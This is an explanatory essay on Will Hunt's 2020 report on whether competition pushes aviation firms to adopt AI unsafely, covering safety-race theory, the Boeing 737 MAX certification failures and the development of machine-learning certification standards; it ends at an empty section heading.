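# The Flight to Safety-Critical AI: Will Hunt's 2020 report on aviation and AI safety

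## The report's question and the theory of safety races

*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* is a report by the policy researcher Will Hunt on whether competition pushes companies to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) before it is safe. Hunt used the aviation industry as the test case. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley, published the report in August 2020. This account of the report is second-hand and relies on Abhishek Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), which appeared on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website on 31 August. According to Gupta, Hunt interviewed people in the aviation industry and found little evidence that competition was overriding safety concerns.

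Hunt worked at CLTC's AI Security Initiative, which dig.watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* describes as a programme on how AI affects security around the world. Hunt was also a policy researcher at Oxford, and later studied semiconductor supply chains and their workforce at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET also lists work as a policy adviser in the US Commerce Department's CHIPS Office and doctoral study in political science at Berkeley.

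A safety-critical system, such as flight control, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause other severe harm. Much of today's AI is built with machine learning, which fits a model to data instead of having programmers write the rules by hand. Engineers often cannot tell from inspecting such a model why it behaves as it does, so they rely heavily on testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) to show that the system does what it should. TEVV takes time and money, so a company in a hurry has a reason to skimp on it. Competition can produce a race to the bottom, in which firms or states lower safety standards to avoid losing ground to rivals, or a race to the top, in which it pushes them to raise those standards.

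### Lax rules and strict rules

States can race each other, just as firms can. Many American companies incorporate in Delaware because its law suits them, and Gupta gives this "Delaware effect" as the standard example of firms seeking out lax rules. Light regulation saves compliance costs, which matter most where profit margins are thin. If companies can move, each state has a reason to relax its rules before its neighbour does. Delaware itself may not fit this pattern, however. Frankenreiter (2022) notes in *Cost-Based California Effects* that legal scholars have argued for decades over whether competition for incorporations eroded shareholder protection or produced more efficient law.

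The California effect runs the other way, towards strict rules. David Vogel, whose 1995 book is usually credited with the term, described a political process in which companies that already faced strict rules in one place lobbied for similar rules in others. Later writers often use the term more simply, to mean that a company applies the strictest rule it faces to all its products, wherever they are sold, because making two versions costs more than making one that meets the strictest rule. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, extends the idea to the European Union, calling it the "Brussels effect". Bradford separates a de facto effect, in which companies voluntarily apply EU rules worldwide, from a de jure effect, in which foreign governments copy those rules, sometimes after lobbying by companies that already comply.

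Bradford's conditions are demanding. The strict jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, capable regulators and the political will to use them. Its rules must govern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it unattractive to split their production between strict and lax markets. Frankenreiter tested the cost-based version of the theory by tracking the privacy policies of 693 websites from late 2017 to October 2019, when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. Only a small minority of the American services adopted GDPR-compliant policies worldwide, and most gave Europeans more protection than Americans.

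A website can sort its visitors by country fairly easily, but the same airliner crosses borders and has to satisfy authorities on both sides. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that strict rules spread more readily in markets with few, multinational firms, as in airliner manufacture. The California effect therefore seems more likely in aviation than in online privacy, though this is an inference from the theory and not evidence that the effect occurs in aviation.

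### How competition can lower safety

Firms still choose how much care to take, whatever the rules are. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe how competition might distort that choice. All three worked at the time for OpenAI, one of the companies their argument concerns.

Askell and colleagues argued that even a company that cares only about profit has some reason to invest in safety, because selling an unsafe product may lose it customers or lead to damages or regulatory action. They thought these reasons were weaker for AI than in most industries, because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and developers and regulators may not be able to judge much better. Much of the harm can also fall on people who never bought the product.

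Care also takes time, and delay hurts a company if the first to market gains a lasting advantage, for instance by hiring scarce talent or winning customers who then find it hard to switch. If one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places worsen, which gives the rivals a reason to cut their own safety spending. Once all of them have done so, their order is about the same as if everyone had stayed careful, but every product is riskier. Askell and colleagues classify this as a collective action problem because everyone would do better if the firms cooperated, but each firm expects to gain by defecting.

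An example with illustrative numbers, which is not Hunt's, shows the logic precisely. Two firms each choose whether to be careful or to rush. Each earns 3 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the careful firm earns 1.

| One firm's earnings | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Firm rushes | 4 | 2 |
| Firm rushes and pays a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

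A firm gets 4 instead of 3 by rushing if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival rushes. So both firms rush and get 2 each, although both would do better, with 3 each, if both were careful.

Askell and colleagues write the condition for choosing care as *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Here *p* is the firm's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful, *a* is the payoff when both are careful, *b* the payoff to being careful alone, *c* to rushing alone and *d* to rushing together. With the numbers above, the left side is 1 + 2*p* and the right side is 2 + 2*p*. Rushing is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*, so in this example more trust would not help and only a change in the payoffs can. A penalty of 2 for rushing lowers the right side to 2*p* and makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Any certain penalty above 1 would be enough. The penalty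 may be uncertain, because regulators miss some offenders or because a rushed product may happen not to fail. In that case, a penalty of 2 deters rushing only when its probability is above one half.

In other games trust does matter, and Askell and colleagues put it first among five factors that favour cooperation. The other four correspond to the payoffs: a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from rushing alone, and a worse outcome when everyone rushes. Fines and liability affect the last two. They think this is the most likely reason that drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not visibly race to the bottom. In established industries, regulators, courts and customers already make firms pay for more of the harm they cause, which raises the "bottom" to a level most people accept.

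The argument depends on several assumptions, as its authors acknowledge. Firms have little reason to race if moving first brings no advantage, and some research on business strategy finds that latecomers often do better. Treating the race as a game played once is also too pessimistic, since firms that compete repeatedly can reward restraint and punish its absence. And a company may underinvest in safety because it fails to see the danger, without considering its rivals at all.

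### A laboratory race and two models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played one of two competing companies and chose each round between Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more each round. If only one player chose it, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 units each, compared with 1 each if both chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

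A winner or tied winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 units each under the 10% maximum, 27 under the 60% maximum and 7 under the 90% maximum. Two players who always choose Unsafe can therefore expect to earn less than two who always choose Safe only in the 60% and 90% groups.

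People rushed anyway, and from the second round on, the average participant chose Unsafe 64% of the time under the 10% maximum and 56% under both the 60% and 90% maximums. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would be more careful under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, but the data did not support it. Participants' general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices in the race either. The gap between the 10% group and the others is modest and should be interpreted with some caution, because the researchers added the 10% group later and its make-up differed. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

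The rival's last move did predict an Unsafe choice. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.3 to 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. There is weaker evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full regression models (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Both results come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their registered predictions had failed. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one, which matters a good deal for Hunt's question.

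In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to AI language models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of play or miscalculated the payoffs, and rewording the task without changing the game could change their choices. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the game does not fully represent a real AI company, but they value it because the experimenter can change one thing and keep the rest fixed.

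Mathematical models offer the same control. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three AI companies that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. An earlier finish improves a company's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by at least

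*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the sensitivity of the contest to an early arrival, and *π* the prize's share of what is at stake. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, measured as a reduction in cumulative hazard. Of this, 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everybody, the threshold is only 0.25%, because the prize goes to one of the companies however fast they all move.

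In Gan's baseline, the racing companies pass through the critical period of development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The common rule lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 6%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and chose *κ* to reproduce that behaviour in the model. The exercise shows how strong the contest must be if companies race that hard, but it doesn't establish that they do.

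*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a different set-up, in which racing is a less certain outcome. Two firms watch each other's progress and can speed up or pause at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, permanent racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate danger both are equilibria, so the outcome may depend largely on what each firm expects of the other. When the danger is high, only restraint, of the two, is an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, which is a current concern with AI developers whose internal models are more advanced than their public ones.

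Gan's companies each fix one level of effort for the whole period and cannot respond to a rival's move, which is probably part of why they keep racing despite a 75% risk. Which of the two pictures fits an industry depends on how large the prize for speed is, how much of the damage from an accident falls on the firm that caused it, and how well rivals can see one another. These facts can't be learned from a model, or from experiments in which participants play for a few pounds with no regulator, reputation or customers. Hunt wanted to know whether firms that have all three lower their standards when a new technology offers an edge, and had to study firms to find out.

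### Why aviation

Nuclear power was an obvious alternative, since its safety requirements are also very high. Gupta gives two reasons why aviation was a better test. Aviation deals directly with the people who use its product, and it is far more subject to market forces. Nuclear power tends towards natural monopoly, a market that a single supplier can serve most cheaply, and a careful nuclear operator with no close rival would reveal little about how competition affects safety.

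Gupta describes thin margins, strong competition, and swings in demand and fuel prices, which make airlines look for savings. Automation could perform more consistently than human operators, and air traffic control collects large amounts of structured data that such systems could learn from. If competition alone made firms careless with AI, aviation would be a reasonable place to see it happen.

Aviation is also an old and closely regulated industry. An aircraft needs certification, a regulator's formal finding that it meets the safety rules, before it can carry paying passengers, and a crash is very expensive for the companies involved. By Askell and colleagues' reasoning, competition in such an industry can only push safety down to a level that is already high. Careful behaviour in aviation would therefore show that strong competition and high standards can coexist, but it could not show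 that competition is harmless where certification and liability are missing. Askell and colleagues also use aviation software as their example of a product whose safety buyers cannot judge for themselves, which complicates the role of customers. Passengers mostly learn that something was wrong with an aircraft after it has failed.

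## What the interviews and the 737 MAX show about competition and safety

Hunt interviewed practitioners and analysed where the aviation industry already used automation. According to Gupta, firms used machine learning for route planning, decision support and predictive maintenance (forecasting when a part will need attention). They did not use it to fly the aircraft, and military avionics appeared even more conservative. Hunt found little sign that competition was overriding safety, and saw signs of a gentle race to the top. Gupta describes these findings as preliminary.

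Gupta's summary uses "automation" and "AI" almost interchangeably, but the difference matters here. Jay Lala, an engineer at the defence company Raytheon, points out that in the early 1970s the first jumbo jets could already land themselves in zero visibility, mostly using analogue computers. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Lala, 2019) treats those autopilots as a model for designers of self-driving cars. Airlines have therefore trusted automatic flight control for half a century, but by 2020 they had not accepted flight control by a model that had learned its behaviour from data.

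In the race to the top, a firm that invests in TEVV early can be among the first to use AI in safety-critical roles, which gives it an edge over rivals that invested less. Gupta adds that aviation firms invest in TEVV unprompted, more readily than research labs and other industries do, and that their openness about mistakes helps everyone improve. "Unprompted" is probably too strong, because a manufacturer that cannot sell an aircraft without certification has a strong incentive to test before the regulator asks.

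### Why aviation firms move slowly

Thin margins make automation attractive but hard to afford. Certification is long and arduous, so a firm is slow to recover its investment in a new system, and a company short of cash may be unable to wait. In 2020 the industry also had no agreed way to demonstrate that an AI system was safe. A firm could not know what evidence would satisfy a regulator, or whether a regulator in another country would accept the first one's approval. Gupta reports that firms were reluctant to deploy the technology commercially until standards existed. They also could not easily learn by trial and error, because a failed trial might kill people.

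All of these are reasons for slow adoption, but none depends on a firm caring about safety. A company that cared only about profit would also hold back from a product it could not certify.

Travellers who lose trust in airline safety after a crash may avoid flying altogether, so one firm's failure can hurt its competitors too. This gives the industry a reason to discourage competition on safety. Gupta gives the example of an Airbus advertisement that implied its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, which Airbus withdrew after many airlines objected strongly. Gupta gives no date and names no airline, so the story illustrates the norm but doesn't show how strong it is.

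The norm against advertising safety may also be less helpful than it seems. If a manufacturer cannot advertise a safer aircraft, it is harder to win customers by building one, and competition shifts to things that buyers can compare openly, such as price, fuel use and the cost of training pilots. When all firms share a loss of trust, each has a reason to want its rivals to be careful. But each bears only part of the damage from its own mistakes, so the deterrent is weaker than if the loss fell only on the careless firm.

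### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Hunt's report came out, Boeing's best-selling airliner, the 737 MAX, had been grounded for 17 months after two crashes that killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives a detailed account of how this happened. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they collected about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews.

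In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines expected to be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. The next month, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft rather than put new engines on the 737. In the spring of 2011, the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, telephoned Boeing's chief executive to warn that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched a re-engined 737, with commitments for 496 of them. One industry analyst estimated that re-engining would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

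Fitting new engines to an old aircraft isn't dangerous in itself, and Airbus had done it before Boeing. But the MAX's larger engines produced extra lift when the nose was high, which tended to push the nose higher still. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft handle like its predecessor, the 737 NG. MCAS monitored the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When that angle passed a threshold, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by 0.27 degrees a second for 9.3 seconds, about 2.5 degrees in all, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but Lala notes that MCAS used only one on any flight. A false reading could trigger MCAS again every five seconds until the reading was right or the pilots disabled the system.

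MCAS was conventional software that was not trained on data. In both crashes, it applied a fixed rule in response to a faulty sensor. The MAX is therefore evidence about what a manufacturer under commercial pressure may do when it adds new automation to an aircraft, even under a strict certification regime, but not about how machine learning behaves in one.

Much of that pressure concerned pilot training. Airlines save money if pilots who already fly one model can move to the next without simulator training, and Boeing made this a design objective for the MAX. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

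The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced several decisions to this objective. In 2013 Boeing managers rejected an engineer's request for an additional airspeed indicator, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. The same year, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that it was new. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn closer scrutiny from the FAA.

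Boeing also had a warning from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot described the result as "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared the test result with the FAA, airlines or pilots, though the rules did not require it to.

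### Certification from the inside

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to "authorized representatives", employees of the manufacturer who check designs on its behalf. These engineers know the aircraft well, but their careers depend on the company they are checking. One representative agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. At least four knew about the ten-second test and did not report it to the FAA. Another raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about faulty sensor readings and repeated activations, which later contributed to both crashes. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

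Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives suggests that this was more than a few individuals' failure. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, uses the survey to argue that auditors must be independent third parties. It also credits aviation's exceptional safety record partly to the close match between the industry's interests and the public's. Both can be true because the industry as a whole may benefit from safety while a particular team benefits from meeting a deadline.

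In March 2016 the MAX's senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on the changes to MCAS.

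On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

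The FAA estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, another bad sensor reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

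Boeing's choices were one of several causes. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, Molloy (2019) reports in *Lion Air Flight 610*. They regarded Boeing as the catalyst but concluded that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. These included poor pilot training, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). American politicians also disagreed about what had failed. In a statement carried by the trade publication AJOT, two senior Republicans on the House committee argued that the FAA had followed its certification process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed another look. If they were right, the process itself was too weak, because it approved an aircraft with a serious flaw even when it was followed.

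### The cost to Boeing and the change in the law

By September 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Lala cites a financial analyst who in April 2019 expected $2.2 billion in one-time costs, including compensation to victims' families, plus $1.2 billion for every month of the grounding. By that estimate, the first 18 months would have cost Boeing about $24 billion, though this is only a rough guide because the pandemic changed the market for aircraft in 2020.

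Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and forbids them to interfere with employees who do delegated certification work. The FAA had already begun its own reforms, and in May 2020 it published a plan in response to a special committee's review of aircraft certification (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2022). But in a February 2021 report, the inspector general concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, 2021).

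### Did competition erode safety?

Some writers on AI risk treat the MAX as a straightforward case of competition eroding safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes Boeing's introduction of MCAS to rivalry and time pressure, and lists the MAX crashes among industrial disasters that companies in an AI race might repeat. The records support much of this account. They link the decision to re-engine the 737 to the A320neo, and Boeing's resistance to simulator training to a promise it made to Southwest.

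Boeing faced pressures besides rivalry with Airbus. The House committee heard from current and former employees who blamed a change of culture after Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, when financial goals began to outweigh engineering. The economist William Lazonick, whose work the committee cites, calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019. A company with that much to spend on shareholders could have afforded more testing. Shareholders can demand savings from a monopoly too, so some of these pressures might have existed without Airbus. But Southwest would have had less power to obtain its training clause if Boeing had been the only seller.

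Hunt's interviews better support a second reading, that the punishment shows why firms are cautious. Gupta cites the MAX this way, mentioning large fines, lost contracts and lasting damage to Boeing's reputation. By the figures above, avoiding simulator training saved Boeing at most $391 million on the Southwest contract, or about 1.6% of the disaster's $24 billion cost. On those numbers, the shortcut would lose Boeing money on average if it raised the chance of such a disaster by more than 1.6 percentage points. The true threshold was probably higher, because other airlines also wanted to avoid simulator training.

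However, a penalty of that size deters only a firm that sees the danger. Boeing judged it extremely unlikely that one sensor would fail and the other would then give false readings, so it did not analyse that combination, even though it considered a slow response by the pilots potentially catastrophic. The rewards also came sooner than the penalties. After the MAX's first flight in 2016, Boeing gave its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. The company's penalties began more than two years later.

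Even the crashes did not reliably make Boeing careful. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported, after a 20-month investigation of aviation safety, that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" an FAA simulator study during tests to return the MAX to service. The study measured how quickly pilots respond to an MCAS failure, which had mattered in both crashes. If the staff are right, Boeing was still trying to shape the evidence on pilot reaction times.

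The two readings are compatible, but they support different conclusions. Fear of another 737 MAX disaster may well keep airlines and manufacturers from putting machine learning into flight control, which is roughly what Hunt found. But this does not show that certification and liability will restrain a firm that has decided it needs a new system to keep a customer. Boeing faced strict rules and had a famous name and a great deal to lose, yet it failed to tell pilots about software that could push the plane's nose down.

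### What the interviews can establish

Interviews are a good way to learn how people in an industry think about a decision. Practitioners can explain why certification takes so long, or why a firm would rather wait for a standard than write its own, which accident statistics rarely show. They can also describe which systems are in use. Outsiders can check much of that against products and approvals, so Hunt's finding that machine learning had stayed out of flight control is more secure than the explanation for it.

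The explanation depends on who was interviewed, and Gupta identifies the interviewees only as practitioners in the field, without giving their number, employers or positions. A regulator, an airline manager and an engineer on a late project would probably describe commercial pressure differently. People also tend to describe their own profession favourably, especially in an industry that is proud of its safety record and depends on public trust. Interviewees who spoke after the MAX crashes would have had another reason to stress caution.

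Even candid interviewees can report only what they know. Teal told the House committee's investigators that he had approved the 2016 redesign of MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to it. If an interviewer had asked him in 2016 whether the MAX was safe, he might have given a sincere but mistaken answer. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the same investigators that he could not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the crashes. Emails show that he and a senior Boeing official had planned a call about Lion Air in January 2019, although it is unclear whether the call took place. The committee could compare what people said with what they had written at the time, which Hunt probably could not do.

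Interviews in one industry also cannot isolate the effect of competition. Hunt had no similar but less competitive industry to compare with airliners. Military avionics comes closest, but its greater caution, if real, is hard to interpret because military suppliers face less pressure from consumers, while armed forces have rivals of their own. Aviation's safety record is also uneven. *Frontier AI Auditing* limits its praise to scheduled commercial flights in developed countries, because other kinds of flying tend to be much more dangerous.

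Slow adoption may have more to do with the limits of the technology than with the firms' caution. In June 2019 Kelly Ortberg, then chief executive of the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace, explained in an interview quoted by Lala why AI would not fly aircraft independently in the near future. He said that a company can get a system certified only if it can work out beforehand how the system will behave in each situation, and that AI fails this condition because it "isn't deterministic". Engineers can make a trained model deterministic, so that it always gives the same output for the same input, but it is difficult to predict its output for every input it might receive in flight. If that was the main obstacle, even firms eager to cut corners would have kept AI out of flight control, and the industry's restraint in 2020 is little evidence of how firms will behave once regulators accept a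 way to certify machine learning.

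## How aviation's standards for machine learning have developed since 2020

In autumn 2026, the aviation industry still had no published standard for certifying machine learning, six years after Hunt found firms waiting for one. But regulators and manufacturers have agreed on much of the method, which builds on how regulators already approve ordinary aircraft software. One start-up has spent years trying to get a product approved this way.

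### How regulators approve ordinary software

The FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), accept the DO-178C standard as the way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. It has five assurance levels, and the software's level depends on the worst effect its failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that must run during testing |
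|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Every statement and every outcome of every decision, with proof that each condition in a decision matters |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: much less margin for error or much more work for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | No set amount |
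| E | No effect on safety | None, because the standard's requirements do not apply |

At levels A to C, engineers divide each requirement into more detailed ones, then link these to the code that implements them and the tests that check that code. A reviewer can follow the links in either direction to find missing functions, as well as code that meets no requirement and may do something nobody intended. If part of the code never runs during the tests, either the tests are incomplete or the code is there for no stated reason.

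All this depends on judging the severity correctly at the start, which Boeing failed to do with MCAS.

A different rule limits how often an aircraft's systems may fail. On a large airliner, each kind of catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This limit comes from regulators' guidance on the safety of whole systems. Some papers attribute it to DO-178C, but that standard does not assign software a failure rate at any level. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so a manufacturer cannot show by flying that an aircraft meets the limit. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor will fail from the records of similar parts. They have no comparable way to estimate how often software contains a design error, so they rely on careful development and checking.

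### Why a trained model breaks the chain

Daedalean, a start-up in Zurich, has developed a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft, birds and drones, including those that do not broadcast their position. The version for aeroplanes, PilotEye, began as a joint product with the American avionics company Avidyne. Aerospace Testing International reports that it can detect a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, from two miles away. Two Cessnas that far apart, flying straight towards each other at 120 knots each, would meet in about 26 seconds.

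The camera feeds a neural network, a machine-learning model made up of many simple calculations whose settings come from training. One requirement might be to detect a light aircraft at two miles in clear daylight. In ordinary software, a reviewer could find the lines of code that meet it. But training adjusts millions of settings. In *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, Daedalean's then chief executive Bas Gouverneur says a person cannot trace how so many settings affect the output.

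Measuring how much of the code runs during testing does not help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that every input exercises all of a network's calculating units to some degree. Testing with a single photograph could therefore give 100% coverage but almost no evidence of whether the system will detect the next glider.

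Daedalean's network does not change after training, and Gouverneur stresses that the same input always produces the same output. But this does not establish how the network will respond to a scene that nobody has filmed.

### Learning assurance for a camera

EASA's solution is learning assurance, a systematic effort to find and correct errors in how a model learned. It should produce evidence that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and can handle conditions it did not meet in training. EASA and Daedalean developed the idea together and published their report in March 2020. A second joint project used the traffic detector as its worked example, and EASA drew on both projects for its first guidance on machine learning, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*.

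Engineers often draw a conventional project as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests of the code, the system and the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

For the traffic detector, engineers first describe the conditions it must operate in, such as distances, weather, light and types of aircraft. They then collect video that covers these conditions, check that the labels are correct and set some of the video aside for testing. In Scerri's interview *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (2025), Gouverneur describes flights to collect this video over deserts, mountains and other terrain in Europe and the United States.

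As the engineers train the network, they record which data and settings produced each version so that they can trace a fault to its source. The network then has to perform well on the video they set aside. EASA also wants evidence that small disturbances to the image do not disrupt the network's output, and a numerical limit on how much worse it might perform on new scenes than on those used in training.

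The engineers next transfer the network to the aircraft's computer, which is much less powerful than the machines that trained it, and show that it has not lost accuracy. They then return to the conventional process, applying DO-178C to the software that runs the network and testing the whole system against its original requirements. The system must also give pilots enough information about an alert to act on it, and record data that investigators can use after an incident.

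The number of independent encounters limits what testing on fresh video can show. If the system spots the other aircraft in all of 3,000 test encounters, and these are independent and typical of encounters in service, the engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000. However, successive frames of video are nearly identical, so thousands of frames of the same glider count for little more than one encounter. The calculation also fails if the test flights left out a type of aircraft or lighting conditions that pilots will meet.

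For some systems, engineers can check every case instead. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with two simplified collision-avoidance systems, which tell a pilot which way to turn or whether to climb or descend. Large tables already listed the correct advice for each situation, and the researchers trained neural networks to reproduce them in less memory. They then checked the networks against every table entry. The networks got at least 97% right, and the researchers stored the correct answers for the rest separately, so that the aircraft's computer could look them up. This guarantees the right answer at every entry, but not necessarily for situations that fall between entries. The method also requires a complete table of correct answers, which nobody can write for everything a camera might see.

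Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have made machine learning compatible with conventional assurance only up to level C, and only for selected applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote a similar policy from EASA's guidance, which initially did not accept machine learning in components at levels A or B, where most flight-control software belongs.

### An unfinished standard

Companies also want an agreed way to produce the evidence that regulators ask for. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International, based in the United States, and EUROCAE, based in Europe, set up a joint committee for this, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*, which the committee published in April 2021, explained why existing standards were inadequate for machine learning and what a new one would need.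 The committee's next publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Taxonomy*, came in December 2024. It is a 25-page classification of AI technologies and offers no guidance on safety.

The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, describes a cautious first edition that would cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and only up to level C. It would leave out information security and how people use the system. SAE's first ballot on the draft had attracted about 1,800 comments, which the committee was still working through. The committee planned a second ballot in March 2026 and publication in June.

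The committee missed the June date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting material, including a study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B. Even if the committee meets the new target, the standard will not provide a way to certify machine learning in an airliner's flight controls.

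### European rules and American cases

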